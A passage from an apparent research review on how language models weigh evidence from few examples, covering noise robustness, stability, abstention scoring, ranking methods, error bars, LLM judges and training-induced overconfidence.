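| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points | 43.7 points |
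| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 8.2 points |

All seven models could identify the better source almost every time, but they differed greatly in how much this affected their choice. Asking a model whether it understands the evidence is therefore a poor test of whether it uses it. Qwen3.5-27B had the worst combination: it nearly ignored the sources' records but often changed its answer when the order of the text changed.

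These tests measured the models' choices, not the probabilities they assigned. Qwen3.8-27B might have become somewhat less confident after the swap without ever changing its answer, and GPT-6 Sol's perfect score is consistent with a reported confidence of either 80% or 99%.

The same models responded very differently to other features of the evidence. When one report appeared twice, Qwen3.5-27B's choices shifted by only 2.0 points. They shifted by 5.7 points when a second speaker passed on the same record, and by 58.7 points when the second speaker had a separate record. This is sensible, because only the separate record adds new information. GPT-6 Sol shifted by 42.3 points in a similar comparison of shared and separate records, but by only 0.7 points when the researchers varied independence in a different set of situations. Neither result alone would justify calling a model generally responsive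 or unresponsive.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the prompts for three Qwen models. When the prompt restated the relevant facts, Qwen3.5-27B's shift after a swap rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below one point with every prompt. Irrelevant padding of the same length also reduced the effect of text order in the two larger models, from 41.8 to 16.0 points in one case. Without the padding test, a researcher might have credited the new instructions with all of that improvement.

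Models can also respond too little to evidence that conflicts with their earlier conclusions. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, reports statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. By contrast, the models that weighed evidence about biological hypotheses changed their probabilities too much after each result. Telling models to update more, or to update less, would therefore help in one setting and hurt in the other.

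### One wrong example in ten

A counterexample should change an answer less if the examples could be wrong. If every example is reliable, a 34 after 16, 2 and 32 rules out "powers of two". But suppose each example has a one-in-ten chance of being a random number from 1 to 100. A number that fits both rules then has a likelihood of 0.9/6 + 0.1/100 = 0.151 under "powers of two" and 0.9/50 + 0.1/100 = 0.019 under "even numbers". The number 34 has a likelihood of 0.001 under the first rule and 0.019 under the second. The odds in favour of "powers of two" are about 500 to 1 after the first three numbers and about 26 to 1 after the 34, a probability of 0.96, so a sensible reasoner would keep the same rule but be less sure of it.

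*Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models keep the right rule when some examples are wrong. Each task had ten examples, and the prompt warned that some might contain noise. The hidden rules included sums in unusual number bases, operations on lists of numbers, and ciphers such as Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. The model wrote its rule as a Python function, and the task counted as solved only if the function was right on all ten new cases.

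The researchers compared models' results when all the examples were correct with their results when some were wrong. Besides accuracy, they calculated a consistency score, the share of tasks that a model solved in both conditions or failed in both. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's results with one wrong example in ten.

| | Atbash (100 tasks) | List operations (250 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with clean examples | 65% | 76% |
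| Solved with one wrong example | 65% | 68% |
| Tasks that went from right to wrong | 15 | 25 |
| Tasks that went from wrong to right | 15 | 6 |
| Consistency | 70% | 88% |

The outcome changed for 30 of the 100 Atbash tasks, but accuracy stayed the same, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown these changes.

However, the wrong examples may not have caused those changes. Changes in both directions were equally common, which is what we'd expect if DeepSeek-R1 sometimes finds the rule and sometimes doesn't, even with the same examples. If every task had an independent 65% chance of success each time, results in the two conditions would match on only 54.5% of tasks. Comparing two runs with clean examples would show how much of the variation is random. The list operations had a higher consistency score, but they give better evidence of harm from noise, because four times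 as many tasks went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

A model can also get a high consistency score by failing almost every time. GPT-4o mini solved none of the keyboard cipher tasks when the examples were clean and 3.7% of them when one in ten examples was wrong, so its consistency was about 96%.

Noise did not always lower accuracy. When models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, rose from 68.3% to 75.3% when one example was wrong, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 50.0% to 24.3%. Li and colleagues developed a method that infers rules from several subsets of the examples, runs the rules, and revises the best one. With one wrong example, it solved 52% of the Atbash tasks using DeepSeek-V3, compared with 26% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but its consistency was only 69%.

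This study is one of the closest to few-example generalisation because it uses ten examples and a hidden rule. But the models never reported their confidence, so the results don't show whether a wrong example made them less sure of a rule they kept.

### The same wrong answer every time

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) shows why agreement between a model's answers to a repeated question is weak evidence that they are right, though people often check reliability this way. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of statistics on how strongly genes differed between two experimental conditions. In one task, the models had to choose the top 20 from a group of borderline genes. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and compared the answers with a reference list from DESeq2, a standard statistical program.

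The comparison used the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no genes.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement with the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Agreement between two wordings of a similar task | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

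GPT-5.2 gave the same list every time, but only about five of its 20 genes were on the reference list (a score of 0.14). Gemini matched the reference perfectly, but chose almost entirely different genes when the wording changed. Claude was perfectly stable under both repetition and rewording, but it never matched the reference.

The wording result is hard to interpret because the two prompts emphasised different reasons for preferring a gene. One emphasised statistical significance and the other emphasised the size of the effect. A model that changed its list may therefore have been following instructions, as Riasat acknowledges.

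Claude's results are also suspiciously uniform. It scored zero even when asked to list every gene below a stated threshold, which the other two models did perfectly. In a ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. A fault in how the table was passed to the model could produce the same pattern. The study uses one data set and gives the models a selection rule to apply, so it is only indirect evidence about how they generalise. Still, GPT-5.2's result shows that ten identical answers can be mostly wrong.

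### Evidence that should change nothing

A new item in the prompt can look relevant without providing useful information. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave 12 models questions that are close to a coin toss, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any choice to answer as a commitment.

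With no data, the models committed 6.5% of the time. This rose to 14.8% with two past prices and to 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators. To test whether the numbers had to be true, Aggarwal ran a second experiment, replacing some or all of the figures with values for the same asset from an earlier date, adjusted to remove any visible inconsistency.

| What the model saw | Share of answers that were commitments |
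|---|---|
| Small panel with the price, its recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel, technical indicators replaced | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure replaced | 36.8% |

The false figures had about the same effect as the real ones. The models had no way to detect the substitution, so even a perfect reasoner would have treated the two panels alike. But the models were wrong to become more willing to answer when given either panel, because even the real figures did not help them predict. With the full panel in the first experiment, their committed answers had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

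"Commitment" also covers some very cautious answers, such as telling a client there is a 52% chance of a rise, which is close to the truth. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel was 7.5% instead of 54.0%. Most of the increase therefore came from models that gave a near-even probability when they could have declined.

Models differed widely from these averages. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed on 4.2% of questions with the small panel, 62.5% with the real full panel and 70.8% when the technical indicators were false. Three other models committed nearly every time, whatever evidence they saw. Four never committed, although one of those four mostly produced output that the scoring program could not read.

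The models understood the panels well enough to answer almost every question correctly when the same kind of panel did settle it, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. A short instruction to decide first whether the outcome was knowable reduced how often they committed to an answer from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

The stated probabilities changed much less than the behaviour did. As the share of commitments rose by 48 points, the average distance between the stated probability and 50% rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. Their answers often changed when someone challenged them, but no model's average reported confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models would have looked stable to a researcher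 who tracked only confidence. Some models gave up a correct answer after three identical assertions, which add no evidence beyond the first, and then reported almost the same confidence in the new answer.

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes games in which the model learns partway through that one earlier observation was wrong. It should then revise the conclusions that depended on that observation and keep the rest. In a separate test, the model must identify observations it could lose without changing its conclusion. Both methods would suit testing rules that a model infers from examples, because they check whether it can identify which examples its answer depends on.

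### Measures built for factual beliefs

Two other methods measure how easily a model abandons a fact it has learned in training. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, call theirs P-StaT. They ask a model whether a true statement is correct, such as "The city of Surat is located in India." They then ask again after placing 100 other statements in the prompt, for instance about invented cities. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that the model accepted at first but no longer accepts:

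retraction rate = accepted statements that the model later rejects ÷ all statements it accepted at first

Across 21 open models, statements about unfamiliar invented things generally caused more retractions than statements about well-known fictional ones, and the rate often exceeded 50%. This in effect tests whether a model keeps its answer when given irrelevant information, since a claim about an invented city has no bearing on where Surat is.

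The second method grades each belief separately. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) pair a statement the model accepts with each of the other statements it does not reject. They estimate from the model's internal activity whether it would still accept the first statement given the second. If it would in 90 of 100 pairings, the belief has a stability of 0.9. The researchers then challenged 12 models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs the models had held with similar probability, the less stable ones changed more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

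A high score makes sense for a well-established fact, but it could be a bad sign for a rule inferred from three examples. A model that infers that a program accepts only powers of two should abandon that rule if told that the program also accepts 10. To adapt either method to few-example tasks, a researcher would have to separate the statements that bear on the rule from those that don't, then reward the model for changing its answer only in response to the relevant ones.

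## How can models be compared on these measures?

Before trusting a comparison of models, a researcher should check where it would rank a system that answers every few-example question with "There are too few data to tell." This system would get full marks for admitting uncertainty. It would also get full marks for invariance, because its answer stays the same when someone rewords the prompt or reorders the examples. Yet it ignores the examples and gives the user no useful information.

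### Scoring a system that always hedges

One remedy is to include questions whose answers follow from the examples. If a user picks 16, 2 and 32 by hand and the rule must be either "even numbers" or "powers of two", the program certainly accepts 64 but may or may not accept 10. A system that always hedges is right on every question like the one about 10 but wrong on every question like the one about 64.

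How the researcher combines the two results also matters. A plain average gives this system 50%. GPT-5.2 got the same average in the bundle comparisons by Hosseini and colleagues when the prompt had no warning, because it answered every settled question correctly and never abstained. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the harmonic mean on some of its benchmarks, which is 2ab/(a + b) for two scores a and b. This is zero if either score is zero, so both of these opposite failures would score zero.

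Another option is to score how much a model's behaviour differs between two kinds of question. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether models express an opinion when asked for their own view but not when asked what experts think. A model that always gives opinions scores zero, as does one that never gives them. The same design would work for hedging. The score would be the share of unsettled questions on which a model hedges minus the share of settled questions on which it hedges. A system that always hedges would score 100% − 100% = 0.

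Researchers can also score the prediction as well as the wording. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that popular benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, while a random guess among four options earns 0.25 on average. He proposes counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) turns these three outcomes into a reward that depends on how much confidence the user requires, τ:

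right answer: 1 − τ

wrong answer: −τ

abstention: 0

An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − τ, so answering is better than hedging only when p is above τ. The always-hedging system scores zero, which can still beat a model that answers everything. If such a model is right 60% of the time, it averages 0.10 when τ is 0.5 and −0.25 when τ is 0.85. For a user who needs 85% confidence, "too few data to tell" is better than that model's answers.

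Researchers can avoid choosing τ by averaging the reward over every value from 0 to 1. If a model states confidence p and answers whenever p exceeds τ, its average reward is p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − p)² and −p², which equal the outcome (1 or 0) minus the answer's contribution to the Brier score. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes this connection between threshold rewards and scoring rules such as Brier's. The always-hedging system must now state a probability, and if it always states 50% on yes-or-no questions, it matches the baseline that the untrained models failed to beat on biological hypotheses. Comparisons should therefore show this baseline beside the models' scores.

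Responsiveness exposes the system most directly, because an answer that never moves scores zero.

### How a combined score hides its weights

Even with these safeguards, researchers who want to rank models must decide how much weight to give each measure. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for explicitness and 0.5 for stability, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Both average 0.7, so the model that ranks first depends on which measure gets more weight.

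| How the two scores are combined | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% explicitness, 40% stability | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% explicitness, 60% stability | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The models' answers are the same in every row, but A leads in the first row, ties in the second and loses in the other two. The harmonic mean has no visible weights, but it puts most of the effective weight on each model's weakest score, as *PRISM-VLM* (2026) explains. For model A, a small gain in stability raises the harmonic mean 3.24 times as much (0.9²/0.5²) as an equal gain in explicitness.

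Rescaling can also change how much a measure counts without changing its official weight. Liu and Ren divide one of their four measures by a value near the top of the range for the models they tested. The results then run only from about 0.79 to 1, so the measure can do little to separate the models, whatever its official weight. Adding another model can also change every model's score, as Liu and Ren acknowledge.

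The choice of weights affects rankings more in some studies than in others. When *BenchScope* (2026) applied random weights to six benchmarks and 4,576 models, the leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. In *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, the top four of seven models kept their places under three sets of weights, and only GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash swapped. *CogArena* (2026) found the same order under four sets of weights, including one that used only one component.

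Part of the difference is probably the number of models, since many score close to the top when there are thousands of entries. Weights also matter less when the same models do well on every measure, but that is a poor assumption for explicitness and related measures. For example, the cautions that Hosseini and colleagues tried made GPT-5.2 better on unsettled questions but worse on settled ones.

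### A single score or a profile?

The alternative is a profile, which reports each measure separately. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, offers a recent example. The study starts from 100 grade-school maths problems and changes them in seven ways, such as paraphrasing them, adding irrelevant sentences or adding instructions that conflict with the task. One kind of change makes the problem unanswerable. Each kind has five levels, and 4,473 changed problems passed the automatic checks. The profile has three measures:

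- Accuracy is the average score for correct answers. On unanswerable problems, a model gets credit for pointing out that there is no answer.
- Stability is the same average, but each problem counts in proportion to how much of its text changed.
- The collapse point is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems.

Golsefid's "stability" is therefore a form of accuracy rather than consistency, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score zero. Each cell below gives stability, then the collapse point.

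| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (accuracy only) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrased | 0.97, none | 0.92, none | 0.87, none | 0.69, none |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 0.97, none | 0.95, none | 0.68, level 1 | 0.73, none |
| Conflicting instructions added | 0.87, level 5 | 0.74, level 5 | 0.69, level 2 | 0.56, level 4 |
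| Made unanswerable | 0.70, level 3 | 0.66, level 3 | 0.71, level 3 | 0.77, level 5 |

A single average would hide that Phi-4 mini, the weakest model at maths, did best on problems with an impossible premise (last row). It scored 0.47, while the other three scored 0.07 or 0.08 because they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The separate scores also show that irrelevant sentences seriously harmed only GPT-4o mini's performance. These are older, mostly small models solving problems that normally include all the necessary information, so the results are little evidence of how well models generalise from few examples, and the table is useful mainly as a format for comparing models.

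Collapse points are hard to compare across models because the threshold for a collapse differs between them. Accuracy of 0.70 would count as a collapse for o4-mini, whose threshold is 0.78, but not for Phi-4 mini, whose threshold is 0.58. The five levels of unanswerable problem are also different kinds of problem, such as missing information and invented evidence, so the level numbers don't measure increasing amounts of one thing. The accuracy at each level would be easier to interpret than the collapse point alone.

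Profiles have other drawbacks. Someone choosing a model still has to weigh the rows, and a developer can advertise whichever row looks best. Each row is also based on fewer items than the total, so some apparent strengths will be due to chance. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar overall accuracy on English questions. Their overall scores typically differed by 1.2 percentage points, but their scores on individual subjects differed by 4.7 points on average. Some of that gap probably reflects real differences in ability, but random error alone would also make two models' subject scores differ more than their overall scores.

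On balance, a profile is the better main result for explicitness and stability, because the right weights depend on the user. A doctor may care most about stated limits, while a program that acts on the model's probability may never read the wording. If a researcher also publishes a combined score, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) recommends showing the separate results and testing how the order changes when the score is calculated in other ways. With two measures, it is often enough to report the weight at which the order changes. Model A beats model B for anyone who gives explicitness more than half of the weight.

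### How large is the sampling error?

A difference between two scores may also be chance. If a model succeeds at a rate p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With 78 rounds, as in Eleusis, and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. But those rounds are three plays of each of 26 rules. If a model always solved some rules and never solved the others, the second and third plays would add no information. There would then be only 26 independent items, and the margin would be about 19 points.

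Results from repeated plays of the same rule are usually partly correlated. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between the rules. With m plays of each rule, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent rounds. For three plays, this factor runs from 1 when ρ = 0 to 3 when ρ = 1, so the margin of error grows by a factor of up to √3, from 11 to 19 points.

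*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which the chance of success is spread evenly across items from 0 to 1. In that case, ρ is 1/3 and the margin for three plays of 26 rules is about 14 points. Playing the same rules endlessly would lower it only to about 11, the same margin as playing 78 different rules once each. Adding rules therefore reduces the margin more than adding plays of the same rules. These margins apply to claims about hidden rules in general. For a claim about these 26 rules alone, only the variation between plays matters.

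Few-example tests are especially prone to this problem because researchers often generate many items from a few templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small maths model sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Ordinary 95% intervals did not widen to match and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

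A common correction is to compute standard errors by cluster, treating all items from one template or rule as a group. Miller found that this tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. Methods that allow for clusters are still unreliable when there are very few groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a set of ten, the intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time. He suggests estimating ρ from earlier results instead.

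Tests of invariance need the same correction, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

### Comparing models on the same items

Two models that answer the same items often find the same ones hard. A paired comparison removes that shared difficulty by looking at the difference on each item. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 items right and model B gets 50. Here are two ways that could happen:

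| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same items | 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 10 points | 7 points |
| Mostly different items | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 points | 14 points |

An unpaired comparison would give a margin of error of 14 points in both cases. Pairing shows that the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, compared with about 20% for a split of 30 to 20. When each rule has several plays, the researcher should average each model's results for that rule before comparing the models rule by rule.

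A leaderboard of fifteen models has 105 pairs to compare. If all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about five significant differences on one measure, and about 21 across four separate measures. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about how they rank need both paired tests and a correction for the number of comparisons.

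### Error bars for small tests

The usual margin of error is based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Miller recommends this method for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

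The fault is clearest when a model gets everything right. After 20 right answers out of 20, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never fail. The Beta update with a uniform prior gives a 95% interval from 84% to 99.9%. The same calculation applies here as for the machine that worked three times out of three, because a researcher with a small test is also generalising from a few examples. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that needs no prior, also starts at 84%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method.

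Their main simulations draw the true rates from the same uniform prior that the Bayesian intervals assume, which somewhat favours those intervals. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were generally still no worse than the usual ones. The choice of interval matters little near a success rate of 50%, where the Wilson margin for 78 independent rounds is also about 11 points.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many more methods on samples of 15 to 100 items and built the best ones into a software package, evalstats. He also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate. For paired right-or-wrong results, he found an adjusted formula more reliable than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Both papers warn against the ordinary bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, because its intervals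 are too narrow in small tests.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations compared eight prompts for the same model. Someone who tested them on 20 items and chose the one with the highest score would have picked an inferior prompt 43% of the time. With 20 items, evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in 3% of trials, but with 80 items it did so in 97%. A small test may be unable to rank the candidates, in which case "no clear difference" is the correct result.

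### When a language model does the grading

Error bars computed from an LLM judge's ratings don't account for the judge's bias. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, using judges that favoured one of them. On rating scales, the rate of false findings was highest when the judge's agreement with people was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small bias can look statistically convincing. For yes-or-no ratings, higher agreement, measured by kappa, lowered the risk, but one simulated judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

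Arawjo built these biases into the simulations, so the rates show what can happen at a given level of agreement, not how often it happens with real judges. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the judge's scores can be used unchanged when agreement is high.

His remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of human ratings to estimate the bias. In its simplest form,

corrected difference = judge's difference on all answers + (human difference − judge's difference) on the sample.

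Suppose a judge rates model A's answers 0.5 points more explicit than model B's. People also rated 50 answers from each model, and on those answers their ratings put A ahead by 0.1 points, while the judge's put A ahead by 0.6. The corrected difference is 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.6) = 0, so the judge's bias accounts for all of A's apparent lead. In evalstats, the judge's scores also get less weight when they predict the human ratings poorly.

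Answer length is an obvious source of such bias, since qualifications make answers longer. In an example with artificial data, Arawjo gave a judge a preference for long answers and had it compare ordinary feedback with a plainer, shorter version. The judge scored the plainer version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. Correcting the scores with 15 human ratings for each version put the plainer one 1.43 points ahead, close to its true advantage of 1.5. Despite this bias, the judge's agreement with the human ratings had been 0.83 before the correction.

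Arawjo advises at least 30 human ratings per model, chosen at random. The judge's ratings then add some precision. For example, 50 human ratings and 1,000 judge ratings give about as much precision as 81 human ratings alone if the squared correlation between judge and human ratings is 0.4. But the method corrects the judge only towards the people who did the rating, so it has no reliable standard if they can't agree on what counts as stating an assumption.

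### What must be equal

Even a precise comparison is misleading if the models were tested under different conditions. In Golsefid's study, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave their final answers directly, while GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 mini wrote out their steps. The researcher set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where possible, but could not set it for o4-mini. GPT-4o mini also graded the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own. Some of the differences in the profile may therefore come from the set-up.

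Every model should get the same prompt, including the same information about how the examples were chosen and whether the model may abstain. A shared prompt can still suit one model better than another, so it is safer to repeat the comparison with several prompts. The reasoning budget, the amount of text a model may write before answering, can matter more than the choice of model, as it did in simple ProteinWorld. Where budgets cannot be matched, each model should be tested at more than one budget.

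Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make repeated runs agree, unless zero is the setting of interest. In one of his examples, doing so removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, so the test is no more precise. It would also remove the variation that researchers use to estimate a predictive probability from repeated samples. Running each item several times at the normal temperature avoids both problems and shows how much a model's results vary between runs. According to *evalci* (2026), this variation can exceed the reported gap between two models.

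Answers also need a common length limit, because longer answers have more room for hedges and stated assumptions. Liu and Ren required 80 to 150 words of plain prose from every model. A very tight limit could remove the qualifications the test is meant to count, so researchers studying explicitness should also report results without a limit.

Finally, the same judge, with the same instructions, should assess every model, and the judge should not be one of the models being compared. Arawjo's checklist includes publishing the judge's exact version, prompt and settings. Researchers should also record these details for the models being tested, because a company can update a model without changing its public name, and a later test under that name may measure a different system.

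## Why do models overstate what few examples show, and what reduces it?

Overconfidence seems to come mainly from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, and usually train it further with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found base models well calibrated on open-ended questions when they measured confidence by repeated sampling. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report that later training often makes models too sure of both right and wrong answers.

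Most of this evidence comes from factual questions. A base model that is calibrated on those can still do badly with a few observations. In the coin-flip study, for example, base models favoured heads before seeing any flips.

### What later training does to confidence

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the change in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They read each model's token probability for every answer option in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table averages their results over the six models.

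| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

Later training made the models right slightly more often but tripled their calibration error. The comparison treats all the later stages as one, so it can't show which of them caused the increase. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to think the rewards are responsible. Fine-tuning on example answers pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, while common reward-based methods push them towards whatever gets the highest reward. In the paper's experiments, another round of fine-tuning after the reward stage restored calibration on seven tasks.

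Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. They showed each model the same answer either as its own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. They suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. For example, a user could open a new chat and write, "I think the rule is powers of two. How likely is that?"

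The benefit may be smaller than their calibration figures suggest. They asked about all four options for each question, and three of the four were always wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved calibration. The averages don't show that the models became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Raters who dislike hedges

Human feedback is one possible cause of overstatement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters slightly dislike hedges, the chat model may learn to avoid them.

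*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for this bias at each stage of training, using models available in 2023. The base and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. The paper also tested how an openly available reward model scored the openings of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings ("The answer is") averaged 4.03, confident ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and doubtful ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") −1.86.

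The ratings behind that reward model show a much weaker preference. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the chosen texts, at 2.72% compared with 2.95%. Raters therefore favoured answers with no marker of either kind, which readers treat as confident. In another of the study's experiments, people relied on these answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty.

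The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' preference. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Under the usual formula, the chance of one answer beating another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between their reward scores, so a difference of 5.89 would mean that raters prefer the plain opening 99.7% of the time. However, the researchers scored openings without answers, which the reward model would rarely have seen in training. Raters may also have preferred the plain texts because the hedged ones were less accurate or less helpful, rather than because they were hedged.

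The account has some later support. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. But neither study tested answers about rules inferred from examples.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently even after training meant to prevent it.

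Suppose a test has 100 number puzzles. The examples settle the answer in 60 of them and leave two equally likely answers in the other 40. A model that solves the first 60 and correctly reports that the rest are unsettled scores 60. A model that solves the first 60 and guesses on the rest scores 80 on average and gets 20 wrong. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will therefore keep the one that guesses.

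If each wrong answer lost one point, both models would score 60, and if it lost two, the guessing model would score 40. Kalai and his co-authors have since proposed "open rubric" tests, which state the penalty in the prompt so that researchers can check whether a model guesses less when the penalty is higher. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because separate tests of hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

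The argument shows why developers have an incentive to prefer models that guess, but not how much of today's overconfidence results from that incentive. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's own summary of the research, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Igoe and colleagues provide better evidence that scoring matters. Rewarding their model using Brier scores nearly closed its calibration gap, though learning the base rate probably helped.

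### When reasoning makes a wrong rule worse

A model that reasons at length can build on a mistaken first guess. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game that mixed normal rules with invented ones. In the chess version, a piece might move any number of squares in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The model had to state the rules after seeing a short record of play in which each piece appeared at least three times.

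Four of the eight models reasoned at length before answering. Most models got over 90% of the normal rules right, but the reasoning models did worse than the other four on the invented ones. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how an error changes from one reasoning step to the next:

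new error = (1 − γα) × old error + random noise

Here γ is how far the model's belief moves at each step, and α is how well the step addresses the real problem, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the error starts at 10, γ is 0.5 and there is no noise. If every step is well directed (α = 1), the error falls to 5 and then 2.5. If the steps are irrelevant (α = 0), it stays at 10. If they are misleading (α = −0.5), it grows to 12.5 and then 15.6.

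They also claim that errors fall as reasoning gets longer, up to a best length, and then rise. The formula alone doesn't imply this. Suppose the average squared error starts at 100, α is 1, γ is 0.5 and the noise adds 1 at each step. The squared error then falls to 26, 7.5 and 2.9, and approaches 1.3 without rising. For it to fall and then rise, the formula needs a further assumption, such as that later steps are worse than earlier ones.

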